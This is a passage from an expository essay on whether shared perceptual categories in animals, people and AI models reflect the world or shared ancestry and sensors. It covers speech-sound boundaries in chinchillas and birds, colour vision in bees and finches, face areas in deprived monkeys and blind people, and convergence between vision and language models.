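| Series | Human boundary | Chinchilla boundary |
|---|---|---|
| "ba" to "pa" | 26.8 ms | 23.3 ms |
| "da" to "ta" | 35.2 ms | 33.3 ms |
| "ga" to "ka" | 42.3 ms | 42.5 ms |

The chinchillas' boundary shifted with the consonant, in the same order as the human boundary. An animal that simply split the training range in half would have switched at 40 ms for every consonant.

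The range does affect the boundary somewhat, though. Ohlemiller, Jones and colleagues (1999), in *Voicing judgements by chinchillas trained with a reward paradigm*, tested four chinchillas and four people with series that ended at either 80 or 120 ms. The longer series moved the boundary to longer delays in both species, by an amount that varied between listeners. Some of the close agreement in the original experiment may therefore have come from giving both species the same range of sounds. But the shared range cannot explain why the boundary depends on the consonant, since it was the same for all three pairs.

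Kuhl and Padden avoided labels by training macaques to judge whether two sounds were the same or different. In a series running from "b" through "d" to "g", the macaques beat chance only on pairs that crossed a boundary between human speech categories, although every pair was equally far apart physically. Kuhl concluded from the animal work that categorical perception can occur without a mechanism that evolved for speech, but that people might still have such a mechanism.

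### Quail and budgerigars

Kluender, Diehl and Killeen extended the comparison to birds in *Japanese Quail Can Learn Phonetic Categories* (1987). They trained quail to respond to syllables beginning with "d" and ignore those beginning with "b" or "g". After training with four vowels, the quail also sorted the consonants correctly before eight new vowels. This is difficult because the acoustic form of a "d" changes with the vowel that follows. The researchers found no single feature that could explain the birds' success.

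However, the experimenters chose the categories and rewarded the quail for learning them. The study shows that a quail can learn a human category, which is weaker evidence of convergence than a boundary an animal places without training. The study also did not test the timing difference between "da" and "ta".

Budgerigars resemble the chinchillas more closely. Their boundaries lie near the human ones for all three pairs in the table, as well as for "ra"/"la" and "ba"/"wa", according to *Categorical Auditory Working Memory in Crows*.

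Captive animals often hear people talk, so they might have learned human category boundaries from their keepers. *Experience with speech sounds is not necessary for cue trading by budgerigars* reports that budgerigars can trade cues without having been exposed to speech. In cue trading, a listener accepts less of one acoustic cue if there is more of another. For example, people hear "say" as "stay" if there is a short silence after the "s", and they need about 24 ms more silence when the lowest resonance of the following sound starts at a higher frequency.

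### Why the boundaries might agree

The simplest explanation based on shared ancestry is an inherited auditory system. Chinchillas, macaques and people are all mammals with the same basic ear, so their agreement may provide little more evidence than a single species would. Birds might seem to be an independent case because their middle ears evolved separately from ours.

The middle ear is the air-filled space in which small bones carry vibrations from the eardrum to the inner ear. Mammals have three of these bones, and birds and reptiles have one. Biologists once assumed that their common ancestor had an air-filled middle ear. Tucker (2017), in *Major evolutionary transitions and innovations*, explains that most now think the air-filled ear evolved separately in these groups. In early fossils the stapes, the one bone that birds and mammals both inherited, is thick and seems to have braced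 the skull during biting.

Evidence from embryos supports this view. *Developmental genetic bases behind the independent origin of the tympanic membrane* describes an experiment that made lower-jaw tissue develop as upper jaw. Mouse embryos lost the eardrum, while chicken embryos grew a second one. The eardrum evidently forms with the lower jaw in mammals and with the upper jaw in birds.

This evidence rules out less shared ancestry than it seems to. A middle ear affects how strongly different pitches reach the inner ear, but it hardly changes the delay between a burst and the start of voicing. The hair cells of the inner ear, which turn vibrations into nerve signals, are more relevant to timing. *The natural history of sound localization in mammals* describes hearing with these cells as basically homologous across all jawed vertebrates. Budgerigars and people could therefore share a boundary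 because they inherited the same kind of receptor. The brain circuits that process airborne sound may be less closely related, since, according to the same paper, this general homology does not explain how animals locate such sounds.

A general limit on hearing the order of events could also produce the agreement. If two events are close enough together, a listener cannot tell which came first. "Da" would then be a syllable in which the burst and the voicing seem simultaneous, and "ta" one in which the voicing clearly comes later. In experiments with pairs of tones, adults put the boundaries about 20 ms on either side of simultaneity.

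But infants tested with tones noticed the difference between delays of 40 and 70 ms and missed differences nearer the adult boundary, so their boundary for tones differs from their boundary for speech. A single fixed limit also fails to explain why the boundary is about 27 ms for one pair of consonants and 42 ms for another. Kuhl reports that the adult boundary between "ba" and "pa" moves from about 25 to 45 ms when the resonances at the start of the vowel take longer to settle. Listeners must be combining the delay with other features of the sound.

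*Revisiting vocal perception in non-human animals* outlines the general auditory approach, which allows for this. On this approach, boundaries fall at natural breaks in the sensitivity of the auditory system, and people and animals use similar learning mechanisms to build categories around them. The approach does not settle where the breaks come from. They are an inductive bias if any system that hears must have them, but a product of common ancestry if they depend on vertebrate hair cells.

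Another possibility is that speech evolved to suit existing ears. Kuhl thinks that languages came to use the sounds the auditory system handles best. People would then distinguish "da" from "ta" near 35 ms because mammals already heard a boundary there. Measurements of speech fit this idea. In 1964 the phoneticians Leigh Lisker and Arthur Abramson measured voice onset times in eleven languages and found that most fell into three clusters, with voicing well before the release, close to it or well after it. But languages do not have to use every available contrast. Japanese has no contrast between "r" and "l", and Japanese adults were barely better than chance at hearing the difference.

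These explanations are compatible. Most likely, humans inherited their hearing and languages adapted to it. If so, the boundary need not mark any division in the world outside speakers and listeners. The vocal cords do start vibrating sooner in "da" than in "ta", but a 35 ms delay has no special physical significance.

Researchers could separate common ancestry from a general limit on hearing by testing an animal whose ears evolved separately from those of vertebrates. Crickets probably cannot hear ordinary speech, but researchers could play them pairs of higher-pitched sounds with the same delays. If crickets also had a boundary near 30 ms, hair cells could not be the reason.

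### How receptors decide which lights look alike

Colour vision shows more exactly how a sense organ can create a similarity structure. Light is a mixture of wavelengths, but each cone (a receptor cell used for colour vision) responds only to the total amount of light it absorbs. For a cone of type i, that amount is

q_i = ∫ L(λ) S_i(λ) dλ

where L(λ) is the amount of light at wavelength λ and S_i(λ) is the cone's sensitivity to that wavelength. Two lights that produce the same q in every type of cone look identical, even if their wavelengths are quite different. This is why a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light.

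Most people have three types of cone, which respond best to wavelengths of about 420, 530 and 560 nanometres. Most birds have four types, including one that responds to violet or ultraviolet light, and coloured oil droplets in their cones narrow the range of wavelengths that each type absorbs. Honeybees have three types of receptor, which respond best to ultraviolet, blue and green light, at about 344, 436 and 544 nanometres.

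Suppose, for simplicity, that each of three petals either reflects or absorbs all the light in each of four wavelength bands.

| | Ultraviolet | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petal A | absorbs | absorbs | reflects | reflects |
| Petal B | reflects | absorbs | reflects | reflects |
| Petal C | absorbs | absorbs | reflects | absorbs |

A person with receptors for blue, green and red cannot tell petal A from petal B, but sees that petal C is different. A bee with receptors for ultraviolet, blue and green cannot tell A from C, but sees that B is different. A bird with a receptor for each band can tell all three apart. The person and the bee group the petals differently, though neither is wrong about the light they detect. Real receptors overlap and respond by degrees, but the conclusion still holds.

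Human and bee colour spaces share some features. Both have three dimensions, and the nervous systems of both species compare signals from different types of receptor. Hues form a circle in both spaces. People see purple when a light combines the two ends of the visible spectrum, and bees have an equivalent, called bee purple, for mixtures of ultraviolet and green.

People and bees evolved three types of colour receptor separately. Early mammals lost two of the four cone types that birds kept, and our ancestors regained a third much later, when a gene for a cone pigment was duplicated. This independent origin gives the world-driven explanation some support, because most natural surfaces reflect neighbouring wavelengths in similar amounts, so a few broad receptors can capture most of the variation. But it supports that explanation only for the number of dimensions, not for which colours belong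 together, and bees and people often group colours differently.

Flowers may have adapted to eyes much as speech adapted to ears. The zoologist Lars Chittka argued in 1996 that bees' colour receptors are older than flowers, because related arthropods have similar ones. If so, bee vision and flower colours match partly because flowers evolved to be easy for bees to see.

### Orange and red in zebra finches

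Receptors determine which colours an animal can tell apart, but the animal might still group those colours into categories in different ways. Male zebra finches' beaks range from orange to red, and females tend to prefer redder ones. In *Categorical perception of colour signals in a songbird*, Caves, Green and colleagues (2018) tested whether females see this range as continuous.

Charuchandra explains in *Image of the Day* that the researchers taught the birds to flip over two-coloured paper discs and leave single-coloured ones. A bird that reliably flips a disc can evidently see that its two halves differ. The females did better when the two colours lay on opposite sides of a boundary between orange and red than when equally different colours lay on the same side. Listeners show the same pattern with "da" and "ta".

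The category might exist because females use beak colour to choose mates. However, *Categorical colour perception occurs in both signalling and non-signalling colour ranges* (Zipple, 2019) reports that zebra finches also divide a range from blue to green, though less sharply. These colours have no known role as signals in this species (Caves, 2021). Zebra finches may therefore have a general tendency to see colours in categories, which communication can strengthen.

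In *Comparison of Categorical Color Perception in Two Estrildid Finches*, Caves, Green and colleagues ran the orange-red test on Bengalese finches, which are related to zebra finches but are black, brown and white. They found no category boundary in that range. Closely related birds usually have very similar cones, so the difference between the two species probably arises later in the visual system.

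English speakers also distinguish orange from red, but the Bengalese finch gives us reason not to count them and zebra finches as two lineages that discovered the same category. If the boundary followed directly from how light and surfaces are arranged, this close relative of the zebra finch, which sees the same light, should have it too. The zebra finch boundary seems to depend on how that species uses the colours, and people have their own uses for them.

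### Colour similarity from text and photographs

Language models that learn only from text can still have internal states that reflect how colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between colour terms inside language models with distances in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal differences for the human eye. The two sets of distances were closely related, and the match tended to be better in larger models.

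Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) extended this to photographs in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, whose main results concern agreement between vision and language models. They asked whether statistics from images and from text would give the same arrangement of colours.

For the images, they took pairs of pixels no more than four pixels apart from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. They sorted the colours into bins and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of bins:

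PMI(A, B) = log [p(A, B) / (p(A) p(B))]

Here p(A, B) is the probability that two nearby pixels have colours A and B, and p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities of each colour alone. If A and B each make up 1% of pixels, they would form 0.01% of nearby pairs by chance. If they form 0.1% instead, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. Huh and colleagues treated colours with a high PMI as similar, and used a standard technique to place the colours in a three-dimensional space so that the distances between them reflected these similarities as closely as possible.

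For the text, they put 20 colour words into simple sentences such as "This color is red", ran these through two versions of the language model RoBERTa and measured the distances between the resulting states. They then used these distances to arrange the words in three dimensions, in the same way as before. They rotated, shifted, scaled and if necessary flipped each arrangement, after which the ones from text and from images both looked roughly like CIELAB.

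The result from images partly reflects how surfaces look in the world. Nearby pixels often belong to the same object, and light falls off gradually across it, so a bright red pixel is likely to be near a darker red one. A program that only counts pairs can therefore recover some of the order of colours. Because the colours were sorted into bins, the program had no information about how far apart they were in the original image files.

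### Cameras and words made for human eyes

The text, the photographs and CIELAB nevertheless have a common source in human cones. CIELAB is based on experiments in which people matched and compared colours. The text and photographs depend on cones less directly.

Most digital cameras have red, green and blue filters over their sensors so that pictures look right to people. They usually have twice as many green filters as red or blue ones, because human vision gets most of its fine detail from light in the green part of the spectrum, and they block infrared light that would spoil the colours. The image file stores three numbers per pixel on a scale derived from human colour matching. A screen then mixes red, green and blue light to stimulate human cones in about the same way as the original light would, so a photograph of a lemon can look yellow even though the screen emits little light of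 the wavelengths we call yellow.

In the petal example, an ordinary camera would record the same numbers for A and B, so no analysis of the photographs could separate them. Binning the colours doesn't solve this, because lights that the camera records with the same numbers fall into the same bin.

The way image files store colour can also make colours that look similar to people occur together more often. Software that shrinks a photograph averages neighbouring pixels, which creates intermediate colours along every edge. It averages the three numbers that the camera recorded, so the blending follows a colour space based on human vision. This could have a noticeable effect in CIFAR-10, where the images are only 32 pixels wide.

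Colour words came from people with the same cones. English speakers use "pink" and "red" in similar contexts partly because the two look alike to them, and they also write that orange is a mixture of red and yellow. A language model can learn how colours are arranged from these patterns alone. To locate their 20 words in CIELAB, Huh and colleagues also used data from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples.

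We would therefore expect text and photographs to agree under either explanation. Like the number tuning that appears in random networks, their agreement gives the world-driven explanation almost no support, because their shared dependence on human cones could easily have produced it.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Different sensors may capture different information, they say, which could prevent models from reaching identical representations. But colour raises the opposite problem, in which sensors capture similar information because people built them to do so.

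Ramidi and Scharp (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. They accept that models trained on different kinds of data share a good deal of structure, but argue that this structure could come from the learning algorithms, the way human brains process information or conditions on Earth. The influence of human processing is particularly clear for colour, because we know which part of the body is responsible and how engineers copied it.

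### People who know colours only from language

People who have been blind from birth can learn which colours are similar through language alone. In 1978 the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked blind and sighted people to judge the similarity of colour names. The judgements of people blind from an early age produced an arrangement much like sighted people's colour wheel.

Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper compared judgements of colour names with judgements of colour samples in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992). People with red-green colour blindness judged the samples differently from people with typical vision, as expected from the differences in their cones. When they judged only the names, their answers were much closer to everyone else's. They had evidently learned from other speakers about similarities they could not see.

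A blind person who says that orange is closer to red than to blue knows something true about how colours look to sighted people. But this knowledge comes from sighted people, so it does not independently confirm that orange is closer to red. The same applies to a language model trained on text.

Knowledge gained from language may also play a different role in thinking from knowledge gained by sight. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007), in *Effect of Congenital Blindness on the Semantic Representation of Some Everyday Concepts*, asked people to judge the similarity of fruits and vegetables. Colour influenced the judgements of sighted people but not those of people blind from birth, even when the blind participants knew what colours the foods were. People can therefore agree about colour names but classify coloured things differently, so a study that compares only the names could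 overestimate how similar two representations are.

### What a bee's photographs would have to show

Photographs taken through filters that match a bee's ultraviolet, blue and green receptors would remove human cones from the comparison. The camera files would also have to store the raw measurements instead of converting them for human viewers. Such equipment is feasible, since in 2024 Vasas, Hanley and colleagues described a video system that records ultraviolet, blue, green and red light and estimates what different animals' receptors would detect.

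A repeat of the PMI calculation would need to show that the bee and human colour arrangements agree more than their receptors alone would make them agree. Finding another neat arrangement would not be enough, because colours blend gradually across surfaces for any camera, so each camera might only recover the layout of its own filters.

To find out, researchers could measure the light reflected by a few hundred petals, leaves, stones and other surfaces. They could then use only the sensitivities of the receptors to calculate how similar each pair should look to a person and to a bee. Suppose the two sets of similarities have a baseline correlation of 0.5. The researchers would then recalculate the similarities from the PMI in each collection of photographs. If the correlation rose to 0.8, patterns in the scenes would be making the two visual systems' arrangements of colours more alike, as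 the world-driven explanation predicts. If it stayed near 0.5, the patterns would have added no similarity beyond what the receptors already produced.

The researchers would also need to rule out the cameras' processing as the cause. They could photograph artificial scenes made of randomly coloured patches, which have no natural pattern. If the correlation rose just as much with these scenes, the cause would be blurring or some other effect of the equipment.

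Finally, they could repeat the analysis with many sets of three filters, including some that resemble no animal's receptors. If most sets arranged the surfaces similarly, neither human nor bee ancestry could explain the similarity. If only filters close to human cones reproduced the human arrangement, the agreement that Huh and colleagues found between text and photographs would mostly be a result of how human eyes work.

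## Animals and people raised without the usual visual experience

When two species share a category, they may have inherited it or developed it from seeing similar things. Researchers can separate these causes within one species by raising some animals without the relevant visual experience. If the animals still develop the category, the experience was unnecessary. If they don't, they either had to learn the category or needed the experience to keep it.

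### Chicks that had seen only one object

Chicks suit such experiments because they can walk on their first day and do not need a parent, so a researcher can control everything they see. They also imprint, which means they become attached to an object they see early in life and stay close to it. A researcher can therefore tell which object a chick recognises from where it stands, without training it.

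*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Justin Wood, a co-author, used imprinting to test whether chicks recognise an object from new angles. Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each in its own white chamber. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, this object appeared on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the opposite wall for 20 minutes in every hour. Wood showed the familiar object in 12 ranges of view, 11 of them new, and scored a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near it than near the other object.

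The chicks recognised their object in the new views as well as the old one. They did so even when a new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen than the unfamiliar object did, so they could not have relied on matching images point by point. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that three images of an object, taken 15 degrees apart, could be enough. Wood at first concluded that a newborn brain already has the machinery to recognise objects from different angles.

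But that machinery doesn't work with every kind of input. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks that saw only line drawings of objects performed at chance after more than 100 hours with them, although the chamber's walls and food had ordinary surfaces. Pandey and colleagues also cite experiments in which chicks failed because the object moved too fast or too jerkily. Most real objects have visible surfaces and move fairly smoothly, so the way chicks learn seems suited to the world they normally hatch into.

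### Networks trained in the same chamber

To find out how much a learner could get from the chamber alone, Pandey and colleagues built a copy of it in a video game engine. A virtual chick moved through the copy and recorded up to 80,000 images, which the researchers equate to roughly four hours of a real chick's visual experience. They used these images to train neural networks by self-supervised learning, which doesn't require labels for what the images show. They then froze each network and fitted a simple classifier to its output, to test whether the network's internal states distinguished the two objects in views the classifier had not been trained on.

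The networks, trained with five different learning methods, scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier had more help than the chicks, because it learned from labelled images of both objects in 11 of the 12 ranges of view. When the researchers trained it on only one range, scores fell but stayed above chance. In a test without labels, most of the networks reconstructed the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one.

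Part of this success came from the networks' design. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so even before training it suits a world in which objects can appear anywhere. Pandey and colleagues measured this inductive bias by testing networks before and after training.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
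| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The untrained 34-layer network did better than the weakest of the trained networks in the first experiment. Design therefore contributes a lot to a large network's ability, as random wiring did to number tuning, but the 4-layer network's ability came almost entirely from learning. Vision transformers, which have much weaker built-in assumptions about space, also learned the task.

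Networks that learned from the order of the images did well and badly on roughly the same views as the chicks. A chick and a network have no common ancestor, so ancestry cannot explain this agreement, except to the extent that engineers borrowed from animal brains. But the agreement may arise because some views of an object are hard for any system to recognise. Pandey and colleagues say they do not know how far the networks and the chicks solve the task in the same way.

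Wood has since withdrawn the original conclusion. Pandey and colleagues now argue that chicks are born with a general ability to learn from how images change over time. Their simulations show that such an ability would be enough, but don't rule out that chicks are born with more. Even a chick that hatches in darkness has had some visual input, because waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before hatching and may help organise the visual system.

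Pandey and colleagues think the results can inform research on human infants, partly because they believe birds and mammals inherited the same sensory circuits. Recent studies of development make this shared inheritance doubtful, as the case of the crows showed. If the circuits were inherited, the chick results would be more likely to apply to people, but any agreement between chicks and people would be weaker evidence about the world.

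### Monkeys that never saw a face

Recognising one object from several angles is different from having a category such as faces, which groups many different things. People and macaques both have patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. These face patches lie in nearly the same places in every individual, so many researchers have thought them innate.

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques without letting them see faces. Staff wore welders' masks whenever they handled the animals, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The three had toys, furry surrogates and daily play, and could hear and smell other monkeys. The researchers used functional MRI, a type of brain scan that measures changes in blood supply where neurons are active, to compare them with four normally raised macaques.

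By the age of 200 days, all the normally raised monkeys had clear face patches. The face-deprived monkeys had only weak and inconsistent responses to faces, or none, but they responded strongly to hands. In the region where face patches normally form, an average of 311 cubic millimetres of their cortex responded more to hands than to objects, compared with 202 in the normally raised monkeys. The face-deprived monkeys' patches for bodies and scenes were in roughly the usual places. They also had a normal retinotopic map, in which neighbouring parts of the visual field correspond to neighbouring parts of the cortex.

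In photographs that contained both faces and hands, all four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three face-deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The normally raised monkeys looked at faces well before they had face patches. Arcaro and colleagues therefore propose that an infant first learns to look at whatever matters most to it. In their account, because the infant looks straight at faces, they mostly stimulate the part of the map that serves the centre of gaze, and that part becomes tuned to them. Face patches do lie there, while scene patches lie in parts that serve the edges of the visual field.

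*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* extends this idea to bodies. A monkey that looks at a face sees the body below it, which might explain why body patches form next to face patches. But the face-deprived monkeys preferred to look at hands, and their body patches still formed in about the usual place, so looking habits probably do not fully explain where body patches form.

The monkeys may have been born with a face region and lost it through disuse. Arcaro and colleagues answer that nobody has found such a region at birth, and that an innate region that disappears without exposure to faces is hard to distinguish from a learned one. Scanning newborns could distinguish the two, but Arcaro and colleagues first showed the face-deprived monkeys faces in the scanner when they were between 151 and 225 days old, by which time an early face region could have disappeared.

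Scans of normally raised monkeys suggest that the face region is not fully developed at birth. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four infant monkeys from soon after birth and found that their face patches emerged gradually. At one month, the relevant areas respond more to faces than to scenes, but respond equally to faces and other objects. The evidence from people is less clear. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* reports a preference for faces even in the youngest infants studied, but those infants had already had time to see many faces.

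*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review from the same research group, reports that the face-deprived monkeys' face regions never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys had seen faces. This may be because there is a critical period for forming these regions, or because the monkeys continued to look at faces differently.

### Faces that people know by touch

In people, the best-known region of this kind is the fusiform face area, near the base of the brain. If it forms because people look directly at faces, those who have never seen anything should not have one.

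*Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity* (Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 15 people blind from birth who handled 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes in an MRI scanner. The fusiform face area responded more to the faces than to the other objects, about as strongly as it did when sighted people touched them, according to MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*. The sighted participants might have pictured what they felt, but the blind participants had no visual memories of faces.

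Ratan Murty and colleagues tested whether the area prefers curved shapes of any kind. When blind participants handled spheres, eggs and cubes, the area showed no preference for the curved objects. The researchers also measured how closely activity in each part of the area rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain. A computer model trained on sighted people to predict face responses from this pattern could also predict where the responses would be in blind people, and a model trained on blind people could do the same for sighted people. The researchers took this as a sign that long-range connections help determine where the face area forms.

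But blind people have touched faces, so the experiment does not show that the category is innate. Neuroskeptic, in *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*, notes that the researchers accept this, but adds that blind people have probably not touched enough faces to become experts as sighted people are. The sample was small, though other experiments had similar results. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) reports separate responses to the sounds of faces, bodies, scenes and objects in 14 people blind from birth. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained blind adults to recognise faces converted into sound, and nearby areas then responded more strongly to those faces. Because of the training, this is weaker evidence about how those areas responded beforehand.

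The connections may depend on experience. In *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, Tian, Xiao and colleagues compared newborns with blind and sighted adults and found evidence that seeing changes how activity in visual areas is coordinated with activity in frontal areas. Wiring measured in adults may therefore differ from wiring at birth.

A difference in experience helps reconcile the results from blind people and face-deprived monkeys. The monkeys never saw a face, while the blind participants had touched faces and heard people talk all their lives. A face area might need contact with faces through some sense, but not necessarily vision. But if people and macaques form their face areas in the same way, seeing faces at the centre of gaze cannot be essential to that process.

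### How much has to be built in

Some researchers think that evolution provides a brain region specifically for faces. The blind participants are their best evidence, since the region appeared in its usual place without vision. They can explain the monkeys by saying that a face region present at birth was lost through disuse, but no scan of a newborn monkey has found one. They can also read the chicks' success after so little experience as a sign that newborn brains come well prepared, but the simulations show that the chicks' task needs much less preparation than Wood first thought.

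At the other extreme, infants might learn their categories with a general mechanism that picks up whatever structure the input has. This explains the results from chicks well. It also explains why the face-deprived monkeys had patches for hands, bodies and scenes, which they had seen, but not for faces. For blind people, the structure would have to come from touch.

Early categories in human infants are compatible with general learning as well. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, analysed scans of 101 two-month-olds who had looked at pictures from 12 categories. Activity in the infants' visual cortex already separated the categories, and living things from objects, though the second distinction was much stronger at nine months. The similarities in this activity matched those in a deep neural network, which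 suggests that infants could learn them from images. Two months is also a long time for such learning, since an infant would take in about 26 million images at the rate Pandey and colleagues assume for newborn animals, about 430,000 a day. However, the researchers left out faces because people may have specialised mechanisms for them.

General learning less easily explains why face areas form in the same place in different people, including people who cannot see. This could happen if an infant inherits a retinotopic map and a set of long-range connections, and experience turns parts of them into areas for particular categories. The face-deprived monkeys had an intact retinotopic map. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that connections between early visual areas follow a retinotopic layout even in people born without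 eyes. The chicks' task provides little evidence about this account because nobody scanned their brains, but a brain with a built-in map could also support the learning that the simulations describe.

However, built-in wiring does not determine what each area will do. Xiao and colleagues describe parts of the visual cortex that respond to grammar and arithmetic in people blind from birth. Some researchers infer that the cortex starts out able to take on almost any function, depending on the signals it receives. Others think that blindness only strengthens existing inputs, and that some of the experiments did not isolate language or arithmetic well enough.

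Another possibility is that a face area isn't really about faces. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, researchers trained models to predict how the fusiform face area responds to pictures, but left out every picture of a face. The models still predicted stronger responses to faces, perhaps because other pictures contain similar features, such as circles. The people who supplied the brain data had presumably seen faces for years, so this result concerns what the area responds to, not how it formed. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, argue that the visual cortex is better understood through what matters for an animal's behaviour than through categories. The monkeys' large hand patches fit that view, since people with gloved hands fed and played with them.

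Built-in maps and wiring, combined with general learning, best explain the three sets of experiments. People may still have a ready-made face region, but the monkey results make one less likely in macaques.

### Why agreement among primates adds little

People and macaques both have face areas, as we would expect on any of three accounts. They could have inherited a face region from a common ancestor. They could have inherited only the wiring, and then grown up in groups where faces were everywhere. Or they could have relied on general learning alone, since two species with similar eyes and social lives would learn similar things. The similarity may extend to more distant relatives, since *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* reports face-selective cells in tree shrews, small mammals closely related to primates.

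Suppose, with invented figures, that if people have a face area, the probability that macaques have one too is 0.95 if the structure of the world favours the category and 0.9 if only shared wiring and upbringing do. Finding one in macaques then favours the first explanation by a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. Rearing experiments are more informative because they change one of the shared causes. The face-deprived monkeys show that a macaque's categories depend on what it encounters and finds important, so macaques and people may share the face category mainly because other members of their own species matter to both.

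Finding a category at birth would not settle the matter either. Selection might have favoured ancestors that recognised faces quickly, much as Quine proposed for the colours of berries, or the category might be a by-product of wiring that evolved for something else. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes networks that respond selectively to faces without having been trained or selected to recognise them. A species whose young hatch alone and never meet their parents would help separate these explanations. Selection would be the likelier cause if its newborns had lost a preference for faces that related species keep, while a preference that remained might be only a by-product.

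## Vision models and language models that agree

In addition to a side study of the colour arrangements that text and photographs share, Huh and colleagues compared whole AI models, some trained only on images and others only on text. This comparison is their main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The two kinds of model seem to have little in common, so if they still represent the same things as similar, the reason might lie in the things themselves.

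The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Huh and colleagues treat images and sentences as two kinds of shadow cast by the same events. A model that learned enough from either could estimate how likely events are and which occur together, which is what they mean by a statistical model of reality. If they are right, models should become more alike as they improve, whether they learn from images or from text. They support this with a mathematical derivation for an idealised world and with measurements of existing models.

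### Counting shared neighbours

Their main measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, starts with a collection of items that both models can process. If one model takes images and the other takes text, each item is a photograph with its caption. For each item, the researcher lists the k other items that the first model represents as most similar, makes the same list for the second model, and counts how many items are on both. If A_i and B_i are the two lists for item i, the score is the average over all items of

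|A_i ∩ B_i| / k

where |A_i ∩ B_i| is the number of items on both lists. A score of 1 means that the models always pick the same neighbours, and 0 means that they never share one.

Suppose that five captioned photographs show a sparrow, a robin, a trout, a canoe and a bus, and that k is 2.

| Item | Vision model's neighbours | Language model's neighbours | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | robin, trout | robin, trout | 1 |
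| Robin | sparrow, trout | sparrow, trout | 1 |
| Trout | canoe, sparrow | robin, sparrow | 0.5 |
| Canoe | trout, bus | bus, trout | 1 |
| Bus | canoe, robin | canoe, trout | 0.5 |

The average is 0.8, which is less impressive given that, with n items, two models that picked neighbours at random would score k/(n − 1) on average, or 0.5 here. Both models also list the trout as a neighbour of the sparrow, but only because the collection has no third bird.

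An alternative measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities at once. For each model, the researcher makes a table of the similarity between its representations of every pair of items. CKA measures how well the two tables match, from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA. They preferred the neighbour score partly because CKA also depends on exactly how similar the representations of unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and this may not matter.

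### Better models agree more

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training method and training images. They tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks and grouped the models by how well they did. The better a group did, the more closely its models matched in which of 1,000 photographs of places they represented as similar.

However, training data may confound this result. Sixty of the 78 models were modest-sized convolutional networks, each trained on one of dozens of image collections, many of them synthetic. A network trained only on synthetic images will probably do badly on tasks with photographs and also represent photographs in an unusual way. The strong models may therefore agree partly because they learned from photographs and many of the weak ones did not. Comparing equally capable models with different training images would help separate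 capability from training data.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to language models from three families. A network has a separate representation at each layer, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, and better vision models agreed more with the language models.

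Some of the vision models learned from language indirectly. CLIP, which agreed most with the language models, was trained on images paired with text, and others learned to classify images into categories that people chose. But the trend also appeared with DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

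The highest scores in these comparisons were about 0.16. With k set to 10, a photograph and its caption shared an average of about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. This is far above the score of about 0.01 expected by chance, but most neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference in how the models represent things.

Other experiments they cite suggest that the shared structure is useful in practice. In one, connecting a vision model's representations to a language model's with a single linear map was enough for the combined system to caption images and answer questions about them.

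### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why models might converge:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have fewer options.
- If one representation is best for the training objective, larger models are more likely to get close to it, while smaller ones may settle on different approximations.
- Neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly, which would lead them to choose similar solutions from the many that fit the data.

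All three could make models agree even if their training data gave a distorted picture of the world. For example, two large models might find the same best representation of a biased collection of photographs. The preference for simple solutions is itself an inductive bias.

To connect these pressures to reality, Huh and colleagues argue that a model with enough data also learns about the process that generated the data. They also suggest that a simple representation may suit a world whose basic laws are simple. The first argument matters more here, but the process that generates a caption includes the person who wrote it as well as the scene.

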